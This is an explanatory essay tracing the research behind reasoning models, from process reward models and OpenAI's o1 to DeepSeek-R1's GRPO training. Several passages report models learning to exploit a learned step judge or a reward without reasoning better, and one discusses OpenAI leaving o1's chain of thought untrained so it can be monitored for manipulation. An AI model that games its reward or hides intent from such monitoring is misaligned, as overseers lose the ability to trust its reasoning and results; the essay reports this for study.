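Researchers still actively study process reward models, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides their uses into test-time scaling and rewards for reinforcement learning.

Step verifiers are better established for choosing and guiding answers. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, given the right search strategy, beat one with 405 billion on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, though the best strategy depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared well-known strategies on eight open models and found that none was best in every case. Step verifiers have also spread beyond mathematics. *FunPRM* (2026) applies them to code, treating each function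 as a step, and *PROMISE* (2026) applies them to recommendation systems. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes their growing use in agents that browse the web or write software, and extends them to data analysis.

Process reward models (PRMs) are more troublesome as rewards in training. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a PRM's scores can learn to exploit the PRM's quirks without reasoning any better, and advises against naively relying on PRMs for the main reward. DeepSeek, some of whose staff had worked on Math-Shepherd, left them out of R1. This complicates the original safety argument, because Ought had recommended process supervision on the grounds that systems would learn to game outcome measures, and they can also game a learned judge of steps.

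Much recent work tries to make verifiers more reliable. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models (PRMs) typically failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests whether a PRM's scores hold up under changes to a solution that don't affect its correctness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) addresses the imprecision of automatic labels, which estimate a step's chance of success from only a handful of continuations. Its verifier also predicts how far each score can be trusted. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes other verifiers that also predict a range of values instead of a single number.

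Some newer judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so they also use test-time compute. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such a judge by rewarding it only for correctly predicting whether a solution's outcome is right. The judge also gets better at assessing individual steps, even though it is given no step labels. This fits DeepMind's 2022 finding that a verifier trained on final answers had learned to recognise good steps.

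## How OpenAI built o1, 2021–2024

In its 2023 study of process supervision, OpenAI trained a verifier but did not change the model that wrote the solutions. Sixteen months later it released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. OpenAI has not published the training method, so the history of o1 relies on interviews, social media posts and press reports. Most of the first-hand witnesses helped build this celebrated model and described the work afterwards, when it was natural to remember the steps that had worked. Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that a lot of the earlier research didn't work out, but he and his colleagues said little about it.

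### Reasoning research before 2023

Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), an online talk three weeks after o1's release, he showed slides from one of his first research meetings. He had asked GPT-3 how many kilos of potatoes a shop had sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilos. GPT-3 gave 46 kilos, the number of bags. When he told it to think about the problem first, it went through the steps and reached 322. He also plotted accuracy against the number of times he asked, and found that an instruction to work step by step raised accuracy considerably.

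These prompted chains of thought were short and unreliable. Parascandolo explained that models had few examples to learn from, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. He said many people hoped that a model could develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

In late 2021 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had a meal with Brown, who worked at Meta, and asked when he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Brown told Latent Space that he had thought AGI was far off, because language models lacked a general way to reason and finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought finding it might not be that hard. Brown did not know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem with reinforcement learning.

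Brown's testimony is therefore evidence that he didn't bring the belief in reasoning to OpenAI. Game research may still have influenced that belief, since Sutskever had contributed to AlphaGo, according to Wikipedia's *Ilya Sutskever*.

The codename of Sutskever's project is less certain. Latent Space's hosts describe the name GPT-Zero as a rumour and say that Brown couldn't talk about it. The name comes from a report by The Information, quoted in the November 2023 video "Q* - Clues to the Puzzle?". According to the report, the team thought that giving language models more time and computing power to respond might eventually produce academic breakthroughs. The report also says that the team tried test-time computation among other techniques, and that Lukasz Kaiser, a co-author of OpenAI's 2021 verifier paper, had a key role. If the report is right, OpenAI had a project on test-time compute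 well before Brown arrived. Brown says that the early work had some success and that later work built on it, but that it did not itself produce the reasoning paradigm.

MathGen, Hunter Lightman's team, is better documented. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly credited it with the process supervision result in 2023. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI merged MathGen with a code-generation team to form an "AI Scientist" team that worked on reasoning. Alexander Wei, one of o1's core contributors, later told Scientific American that he was on a team called MathGen, so the name was evidently kept or revived.

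### The first convincing results

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, gives the earliest first-hand date for the breakthrough. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that a project called "RLSlow" produced the first convincing results in mid-2023, which gave the researchers confidence that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and "Szymon", presumably Szymon Sidor, another of o1's leaders, spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes and wondering how to alert people.

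Brown joined OpenAI in July 2023, either after RLSlow's first convincing results or soon before them, so they can't have owed much to him. He told Latent Space that he saw conclusive signs in October or November of that year. The two dates are compatible, because Brown describes the progress as gradual and the two men may have wanted different amounts of evidence. Lightman recalls that Brown kept asking for longer thinking as the project went on. Brown's counterfactual credit is therefore probably for pushing an existing project further towards test-time compute.

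Brown's posts from July 2023, which the video quotes, also connect o1 to Andy Jones's study of Hex. Brown cited the study when he announced that he would look for a general version of the reasoning methods used in games. He argued that people would accept answers that cost a thousand times more if they got a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. So at least one of o1's builders treated Jones's result as a reason for the work.

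Brown also gave a safety reason for test-time compute. A developer might spend a million dollars on a model's answers to see what a more capable future model would be like, and so get a warning it would otherwise lack. This argument does not depend on anyone checking the model's reasoning.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Anonymous sources told Reuters that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, in a story TRT World carried as *OpenAI staff warned board of discovery 'that could threaten humanity'*. One source said a model called Q* could solve grade-school mathematics problems when given vast computing resources. Reuters could not obtain the letter or verify what the model could do.

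GPT-4 could already solve most grade-school problems, so that description doesn't explain the excitement. Palazzolo gives a more informative description in *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*, saying that Q* solved problems it had not seen before. In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reported that Jerry Tworek, o1's overall lead, had worked on an approach first known as Q-Star and Strawberry and later as o1. "Strawberry" had no technical meaning. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that, as far as he could tell, somebody was eating strawberries when the team needed a codename.

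### Saving data, and the argument over resources

Many of Brown's colleagues were interested in reasoning and reinforcement learning because they expected to run out of good training data before they ran out of computing power, so they wanted models to learn more from the data they had. This reason appears in none of the three accounts. Brown told Latent Space that for much of the team the work "was not really about scaling test time compute".

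Other evidence supports him. TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company*, citing The Information, links the 2023 breakthrough to training on computer-generated data. In a talk quoted in the 2023 video, Kaiser predicted that chains of thought would help models generalise from less data. OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), calls the training process "highly data-efficient".

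This gives the engineering account some support. Researchers worried about data would have trained models to reason by reinforcement learning even if nobody had mentioned Go, poker or oversight. But they might have been slower to see the value of longer answers, so Brown's persistence could have mattered there.

Even after the first good results, the decision to commit heavily to reasoning was not obvious, and OpenAI's researchers disagreed about how important the results were. The company was smaller then and had less computing power, so anything it gave to reasoning was unavailable for other work. Brown recalls a colleague who left for a rival laboratory before the release and thought that OpenAI was overestimating the importance of the Strawberry models. The colleague reconsidered when o1 came out and the rival redirected its whole research agenda towards reasoning.

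Brown credits OpenAI's leaders with that decision. He also told Sequoia Capital that many researchers had lost faith in deep reinforcement learning after GPT-3 succeeded without it, which would have made such a bet less likely elsewhere. But he was an OpenAI employee speaking about his employer's judgment.

According to TechCrunch's 2025 account, which draws on interviews with the researchers, OpenAI set up an "Agents" team under Daniel Selsam after the 2023 breakthrough to develop the method further. That team's work became part of the larger project that produced o1. Selsam had earlier worked on automated theorem proving, a field with its own tradition of search.

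### Longer thinking and backtracking

Brown and his colleagues wanted a model that could recognise its mistakes and try another approach, and they discussed many times how to build this in. Brown told Sequoia Capital that they decided to let the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline". Both abilities then appeared almost on their own.

Lightman had not expected to see this in a model that only predicts one token after another. He changed his mind when a model trained with the new method, after "a bunch of fixes and changes", beat all of MathGen's custom-built systems on mathematics tests. When the model got stuck, it wrote in its chain of thought that something was wrong and went back to look for another approach, which the team called backtracking. Ilge Akkaya also saw backtracking in mathematics, which made her hopeful that the method would work in other subjects.

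In OpenAI's online talk, Ahmed El-Kishky attributed these behaviours to reinforcement learning. He said that a prompt gives developers little control over how a model thinks, whereas training teaches it to use its chain of thought productively. He showed a model decoding a message, with one decoded phrase as a guide. It tried and abandoned anagrams and simple substitutions, and eventually found that the alphabet positions of each pair of coded letters averaged to the position of one real letter.

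Such training could produce backtracking without anyone designing it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a ten-step problem about 35% of the time. If it detects half of its mistakes and redoes those steps once, with the same 90% success rate, it will solve the problem about 57% of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore favours chains of thought that contain corrections, as long as the model already produces some corrections.

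Without changes, the process supervision method that Lightman and OpenAI published in 2023 would have discouraged a model from recovering from its mistakes, the behaviour that convinced him. Its verifier multiplied the scores of all the steps, so a solution that went wrong and then recovered would have scored badly even if its answer was right. OpenAI could have changed the scoring to reward recovery, and it hasn't said whether it used step-level rewards for o1.

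### What o1 scored, and what the older methods added

OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The table compares o1's scores with those of GPT-4o and o1-preview, the early version OpenAI released in September 2024.

| Model | AIME, one answer | AIME, vote over 64 | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, vote over 64 |
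|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

(The announcement's main text gives GPT-4o 12% on AIME, without explaining the difference.)

Voting added 4 points to GPT-4o's AIME score. When each model gave a single answer, o1 scored 65 points more than GPT-4o, so most of the improvement must have come from the new training and the longer chains of thought that went with it. On GPQA Diamond, voting added less than a point to o1's score.

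OpenAI got o1's highest AIME score, 93%, by sampling 1,000 solutions to each problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function, the procedure from its 2021 verifier paper. On a 15-question exam, o1 missed 3.9 questions on average with one answer per question, 2.5 with voting and 1.1 with ranking, so ranking eliminated nearly three-quarters of the errors that remained after the new training. Ranking used far more samples than voting, but votes in earlier work had levelled off at around 100 samples, so the scoring function was probably responsible for much of the gain from 83% with voting to 93% with ranking. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the scoring function on final answers or on steps.

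The older methods also helped in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same conditions as the human contestants. The model had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. OpenAI sampled many candidate programs and chose which to submit using the contest's public tests, tests that the model wrote, and a learned scoring function. The system scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Choosing submissions at random would have scored 156 on average.

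With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold. It could evidently write much better programs than its selection method could pick out, as researchers had found with weaker models. Under contest rules, a better selection method could have added up to 149 points, so OpenAI still had a practical use for research on verifiers.

Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had debated before the launch whether people would be disappointed that the model wasn't better at everything.

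### OpenAI's safety reasons in 2024

In 2023 OpenAI argued that process supervision was safer because it rewarded a chain of thought that people endorsed. When it announced o1, however, the company said that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. It wanted to be able to read the chain of thought for signs that the model was, for instance, manipulating the user, and this would work only if the model expressed its thoughts freely.

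A developer could reward correct mathematical steps without breaking that rule. Still, OpenAI had gone from recommending that people shape the chain of thought to recommending that, in important respects, they leave it alone and monitor it. If the 2023 argument had been the reason for building o1, the announcement would probably include it, but it doesn't.

OpenAI also reported a safety benefit. It taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, and the model gave safe answers to 93.4% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. That is evidence that reasoning can help with alignment, but OpenAI could measure this benefit only after it had built a reasoning model.

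Some of the concern about safety also seems to have followed from the research. Pachocki describes his alarm as a reaction to the 2023 results. The 2023 video quotes a timeline from The Information in which Sutskever developed reservations about the technology after his breakthrough and then formed OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. If these accounts are accurate, progress in reasoning prompted some of OpenAI's alignment work, which is the reverse of the order in the oversight account.

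Safety researchers were also interested in Brown's work on games. He told Latent Space that they had contacted him about Cicero, his program for the board game Diplomacy, in which a separate planning system steered a language model. They saw this design as a promising way to keep such systems under control.

### The people on o1's list

OpenAI published a list of o1's contributors, including 21 "foundational contributors" and seven leaders of the reasoning research. The table shows how many people who wrote earlier papers appear on the list.

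| Earlier paper | Authors on o1's list | Names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verifiers, 2021 | 7 of 12 | Cobbe and Kosaraju (foundational); Chen, Kaiser and Tworek (leadership); Hesse; Bavarian |
| OpenAI's process supervision study, 2023 | 5 of 10 | Cobbe, Kosaraju, Lightman and Sutskever (foundational); Baker |
| DeepMind's process supervision study, 2022 | 2 of 9 | Song (foundational); Uesato |
| Google's majority voting, 2022 | 1 of 8 | Wei (foundational) |
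| Brown and Sandholm's poker search, 2017 | 1 of 2 | Brown (foundational) |
| OpenAI's summaries from human feedback, 2020 | 1 of 9 | Voss |

The verifier paper has the most authors on the list, including Tworek, who led the whole project, but it gave no alignment reason for its work. The summarisation paper, which did give an alignment reason, has one author on the list.

The process supervision study had both kinds of motive, and four of its authors were foundational contributors to o1. But Jan Leike, the author most closely associated with alignment, is not on o1's contributor list (the Leike listed is Reimar Leike). People who left OpenAI before the release could still be listed. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the company's safety team, is on the list, although The Information reported in spring 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed him. Jonathan Uesato, first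 author of DeepMind's study, is listed under evaluations for dangerous capabilities, not reasoning research.

The overlap is good evidence that OpenAI's mathematics researchers brought useful skills to o1. People who had spent years on verifiers would know which problems make good training material and how a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Those skills are equally useful whether people learned them to make AI safer or to make it better at mathematics. Showing that the alignment aim made the difference would require evidence that these people would otherwise have worked on something else. Lightman has said that his team's core aim was to improve reasoning, which suggests that most of them would have done similar work anyway.

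Some overlap was likely anyway, because OpenAI was fairly small and would naturally have put its mathematics specialists on a project that used mathematics. 14 of the 21 foundational contributors wrote none of the papers in the table. Akkaya had joined OpenAI to work on robotics.

### What outsiders could infer about the method

Outside researchers had no paper to read, so they worked from the wording of OpenAI's announcement. *o1 tutorial*, a set of slides, infers that the training signal came from problems with checkable answers and that o1 used its extra test-time computation to produce one stream of text. It also assumes that o1 was a single model that learned its reasoning behaviours instead of copying them from expert examples. Jason Rute commented on the day of the release in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), a discussion thread for theorem-proving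 researchers. He wrote that the approach was very reminiscent of what already worked in their field, which was search at test time combined with self-improvement through reinforcement learning.

If the tutorial's assumptions are right, o1 needed neither AlphaGo's tree search nor a process reward model to produce a single answer. OpenAI could still have used either in training, for example to find good solutions for the model to learn from. The builders described the method only in general terms in their interviews, so what they said doesn't rule this out.

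The interviews are also vague about the engineering. Brown said that the idea was simple but that scaling it up took a lot of work, as it had with GPT-2 and its successors. Lightman mentioned fixes and changes without naming any. If a few of those fixes were what made the method work after several groups had already tried it, much of the credit belongs to whoever found them, and OpenAI has not said who that was.

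## DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and the work outside OpenAI

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but in January 2025 DeepSeek published a method that produced similar results without a step-level verifier or tree search. Whether DeepSeek could have found it without the example of o1 depends partly on what teams outside OpenAI had already worked out when o1 was released in September 2024.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning before o1

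Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at ByteDance published a very similar training method in *ReFT*, eight months before o1's release. They first fine-tuned a model briefly on worked solutions written by GPT-3.5. The model then attempted the same questions repeatedly, and a program compared each final answer with the known one, with no reward model involved. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer that was a number could earn 0.1, and a solution with no usable answer earned 0. This was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although Luong and colleagues called it reinforced fine-tuning.

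The method raised the GSM8K score of CodeLLAMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, from 43.6% to 53.3%. A method closer to STaR, which trained only on the right answers, reached 44.7%. The gain from reinforcement learning was smaller on a multiple-choice test, where the researchers suspected that the model was exploiting the reward, since a model can choose the right letter after faulty reasoning.

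A month later, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek later used for R1. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward at every token. An answer counts as good if it does better than predicted. GRPO doesn't need that network because it samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

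Shao and colleagues trained a reward model with Math-Shepherd's method and used its scores as the reward. Sampling 64 answers per question, they raised their 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Scoring every step worked better than scoring only the whole solution. GRPO with a reward model also beat a simpler method that checked answers by rule. But the simpler method never penalised wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward model caused the improvement.

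In February 2024, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made majority voting more accurate but didn't raise the chance that at least one of many samples was right. They concluded that the training had made the model more likely to give right answers it could already find, without improving its fundamental abilities. Even so, a model trained with the same algorithm soon matched o1.

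Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, did without questions and answers altogether. They trained Mistral 7B to write a short hidden thought after every token of ordinary web text, and rewarded thoughts that helped it predict what came next. The reward for a thought was

*r* = log *p* − log *p̄*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the real continuation after that thought, and *p̄* is the average over the thoughts it had sampled at the same point. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 5.9% to 10.9% without any training on such problems, and the gain grew with the length of the thoughts. So six months before o1, researchers had published evidence that a model could be trained to benefit from longer thinking. But they fixed the length in advance, so the model could not learn to think for longer when a problem was hard. A follow-up, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), went in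 the other direction and trained the model to do without written thoughts.

Two Google DeepMind teams, led by Caglar Gulcehre and Avi Singh, had also worked on the training half of the problem. In 2023 they trained models on the models' own filtered answers, much as STaR had. *Agent Q* (2024), published a month before o1's release, groups their methods with STaR and says such methods tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

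| Work | Source of the reward | Length of the reasoning | GSM8K before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues, January 2024 | a program checks the answer | at most 1,024 tokens | 43.6% → 53.3% |
| Shao and colleagues, February 2024 | a trained reward model | at most 1,024 tokens | 82.9% → 88.2% |
| Zelikman and colleagues, March 2024 | better prediction of the following text | fixed by the researchers | 5.9% → 10.9% |

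By the spring of 2024, researchers outside OpenAI had published a rule-based reward, the group comparison, and evidence that longer thoughts help, but in three separate papers. None of the three set-ups let a model develop reasoning thousands of tokens long.

### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek describes two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero is the simpler one and the better evidence, because DeepSeek trained it from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone. It skipped the worked solutions that ReFT had used at the start. Training repeats these steps:

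1. The model receives a question and a short instruction to write out its reasoning before the answer. The instruction doesn't ask it to check its work or to follow any particular strategy.
2. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the question.
3. A program gives each answer a reward for being correct, and another for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format.
4. The program computes the advantage of each answer, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / std, where *r*ᵢ is that answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.
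5. The algorithm adjusts the network to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven of the eight were right, each right answer would get only about +0.38, and the wrong one about −2.65. A right answer therefore counts for more on a hard question, where right answers are rare, than on an easy one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no answer differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

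Two further terms limit how far an update can move the model. For each answer, training maximises

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A*) − *βD*

Here *ρ* is the answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Once a good answer has become 1 + *ε* times as likely, raising its probability further brings no benefit. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

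In the preprint, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME with one answer per question rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and a vote over 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The version published in Nature in September 2025 gives 77.9% for a single answer instead of 71.0%. The September 2024 figures for o1 were 74.4% with one answer and 83.3% with the vote. R1-Zero was weaker than o1 at programming, with a rating of 1,444 on the contest site Codeforces, compared with 1,843.

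The average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward had no term for length. The model also began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches. In DeepSeek's best-known example, a partly trained version stops partway through some algebra, writes that it has had an "aha moment", and starts the problem again. OpenAI's researchers had described the same behaviour in o1, and DeepSeek's account makes it much more credible that nobody had to design it.

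Some of the extra length could have been a side effect of the algorithm. The DeepSeekMath version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is then penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 100 tokens, which favours long mistakes over short ones. The formula DeepSeek printed for R1-Zero leaves out this division, so the effect may not have applied. Even if it did, it wouldn't explain why accuracy rose so much.

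The choice of GRPO over PPO may also have mattered for answer length and for how well success could be predicted. In its usual form for language models, PPO penalizes the model at every token for departing from the reference model, which DeepSeek points out may discourage long answers. PPO's second network also has to predict from a half-written answer whether it will succeed, which is harder when the model may later revise its reasoning. In DeepSeek's tests on MATH, PPO with one parameter at its common default of 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close when that parameter was set to 1.

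ReFT had used PPO with the penalty at every token, and its settings imply the same factor of 0.95. A reward that arrives 100 tokens later contributes only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its value directly, so the second network has to supply the rest of the signal. This supports the engineering account, because a team could have had the right idea in early 2024, kept the default settings, and concluded that long reasoning was not worth pursuing.

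### What DeepSeek added to make R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, retrained the base model on these and 200,000 samples of other kinds, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1.

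In that last round, DeepSeek went back to using reward models trained on ranked responses, as in RLHF, to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, explains that this was feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Research on human feedback therefore deserves some credit for the finished model, but the model's ability to reason came mostly from rewards based on checking its answers.

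DeepSeek also measured something close to an alignment tax. To stop R1 from mixing languages, it rewarded chains of thought for staying in one, which made them easier for people to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. OpenAI had claimed in 2023 that rewarding reasoning people endorse improves performance. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI rewarded correct steps and DeepSeek rewarded a consistent language. Together they suggest that the tax can be positive or negative, depending on what people want from the reasoning.

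### The methods that DeepSeek tried and dropped

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search. It gives three reasons for dropping the first:

- In general reasoning it is hard to say what counts as a single step.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A model under training will find ways to exploit a learned judge. Retraining the judge to keep up costs computing power and complicates the whole process.

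DeepSeek considered process reward models good for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but found that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small relative to the extra computation they needed.

This reversal came less than a year after Shao and colleagues had found step-level rewards better than rewards for whole solutions, but the two findings are compatible. The 2024 answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, and a short solution to a school problem divides naturally into steps, unlike a chain of thought that runs to thousands of tokens and includes corrections. R1-Zero also went through thousands of training steps, which gave it more opportunity to exploit a flawed reward model.

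DeepSeek based its tree search on AlphaGo. It had the language model mark off its reasoning steps, searched over them guided by a value model, and retrained both models on the answers it found. A language model can continue a text in far more ways than a player can continue a game of chess, so DeepSeek capped the number of branches at each point. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough, and the search couldn't keep improving without a better one. DeepSeek found that tree search, like process reward models, could help a trained model at test time but not drive the training.

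Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi k1.5 describes similar choices. The company says it used a simple form of reinforcement learning without tree search, value functions or process reward models. It names longer contexts and better optimisation as the key ingredients.

R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 are good evidence that a reasoning model in January 2025 needed neither step-level supervision nor tree search, if its base model was strong enough to solve some problems unaided. This weakens the strongest versions of the oversight and game-search accounts, which treat a particular technique as the decisive contribution. But DeepSeek warns that its failures with these methods do not prove that they can't work, and a team with better step labels might have had more success.

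### How much they learned from o1

Both Chinese teams already knew that o1 worked. DeepSeek opens its paper by crediting o1 as the first series of models to scale test-time compute by lengthening the chain of thought. OpenAI had also said it used reinforcement learning and had published its two scaling charts. A team that knows this can persist through poor early results and justify spending far more on a training run than it would on a speculative idea.

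DeepSeek's plans from before o1 strengthen this objection. In February 2024 Shao and colleagues proposed making reinforcement learning more effective with new kinds of questions, tree search for finding better answers, algorithms that tolerate unreliable rewards, and reward models that generalise better or judge individual steps. They did not propose longer answers, or replacing the reward model with a rule. Without o1's example, they would probably have spent longer on tree search and on reward models that judge individual steps, both of which DeepSeek later dropped.

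The objection applies more to length than to the reward. ByteDance had used a rule-based reward without an example from OpenAI to follow. But in tests DeepSeek let R1 write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, 32 times the limit that Shao and colleagues had set in training, and o1 is the obvious reason for allowing so many. Even without o1, the failure of tree search and process reward models might eventually have pushed DeepSeek towards simpler methods.

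Other labs knew that o1 worked, but not how to build it. *OpenRFT* (December 2024) lists several attempts to reproduce it. Some teams fine-tuned models to imitate collected examples of reasoning, while others used reinforcement learning and let the model explore. DeepSeek wrote in January 2025 that none of the published work on process reward models, reinforcement learning or search had matched o1's general reasoning. So DeepSeek deserves credit for finding and publishing a simple method that worked, but its success can't show that the field would have found long reasoning without OpenAI.

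### What DeepSeek inherited

DeepSeek developed GRPO on questions from GSM8K and MATH, and it reported that R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, the test set from OpenAI's process supervision study. For R1's reinforcement learning, it assembled a larger collection that included 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 science questions, so the older datasets served mainly as tests and as material for the team's earlier work on its method.

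RLHF influenced the algorithms more than it influenced the rewards. Luong and colleagues name the use of PPO to fit models to human preferences as the work closest to theirs, and they copied the design of their value network from a 2019 OpenAI paper on human preferences. Shao and colleagues wrote that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, because reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. They also explain that PPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model was meant to stop a model from over-optimising a learned reward. R1-Zero had no learned reward, but DeepSeek kept a version of the penalty and had to update the reference model periodically so that R1-Zero could keep exploring.

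This supports giving oversight research modest credit. RLHF had given engineers tested methods for applying reinforcement learning to large language models, and both ByteDance and DeepSeek built on them. But PPO was a general-purpose algorithm before anyone used it with human feedback, and the STaR paper had connected checked answers to reinforcement learning without human feedback.

DeepSeek's link to step verifiers is more direct. Peiyi Wang, first author of Math-Shepherd, was a core contributor to DeepSeekMath, and DeepSeek's R1 paper counts both papers among the team's previous work. The team therefore knew from experience what learned judges could and couldn't do. In DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues noted that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were reportedly wrong. They hoped for help from OpenAI's oversight research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies whether a weaker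 supervisor can train a stronger model, and expected it to bring "a fundamental change" to learning algorithms.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek instead avoided unreliable judges by training on questions that a program could mark. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Proofs were among the tasks for which step-by-step supervision had seemed most useful, so R1's success is little evidence about whether proofs need it.

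## How much sooner the paradigm came: base models, parallel discovery and a simple calculation

DeepSeek's method works only if the base model already gets some training questions right, because a program can't reward right answers that the model never produces. If good enough base models appeared only around 2023 or 2024, researchers couldn't have used an idea from 2017 or 2021 until then, and having it early brought the paradigm forward very little. This argument limits the credit that oversight research, game search or any other source deserves. The limit depends on when base models were ready and how long researchers then took to use them.

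### Brown's remarks on timing

Noam Brown accepts much of the argument. He told Latent Space that a base model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, and that this partly explains why reasoning models appeared when they did. He thought the approach would have gained almost nothing with GPT-2, just as a pigeon wouldn't get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. STaR supports his view, reporting that GPT-2 couldn't get started even on simple addition.

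But in the same answer, Brown said the paradigm could have come earlier. When a host suggested the timing might just reflect better base models and data, Brown disagreed, pointing to OpenAI's decision to invest in its early results.

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported a much bolder claim from Brown, that some reasoning systems could have come 20 years earlier. This can't apply to language models if GPT-2 was still too weak, but it could apply to games. Brown's lecture slides describe how the annual computer poker competition became a contest to scale up models, and his evidence for the value of planning comes from a 2017 paper. A poker program can plan without a language model, so researchers could have built such a program as soon as they had the algorithm and enough computing power. If he meant systems like that, his two remarks are consistent, and we can't use the 20-year figure to estimate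 how much sooner o1 could have come.

In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says that the company was beginning experiments with test-time compute in 2020, just after training GPT-3. He says OpenAI staff were already trying to get a model to operate a computer before some of them left to found Anthropic, but that idea also had to wait years, until models could handle images and other inputs well enough.

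### Whether training adds abilities or brings them out

If reasoning training mainly brings out abilities that a base model already has, the date of the paradigm's arrival depends heavily on base models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested that premise by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with checked answers. They measured each model's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts. The table shows their longest run, with Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

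| Problems | One attempt, before → after | 256 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 9.9% → 42.5% | 67.2% → 64.3% |
| New problems from the same source | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
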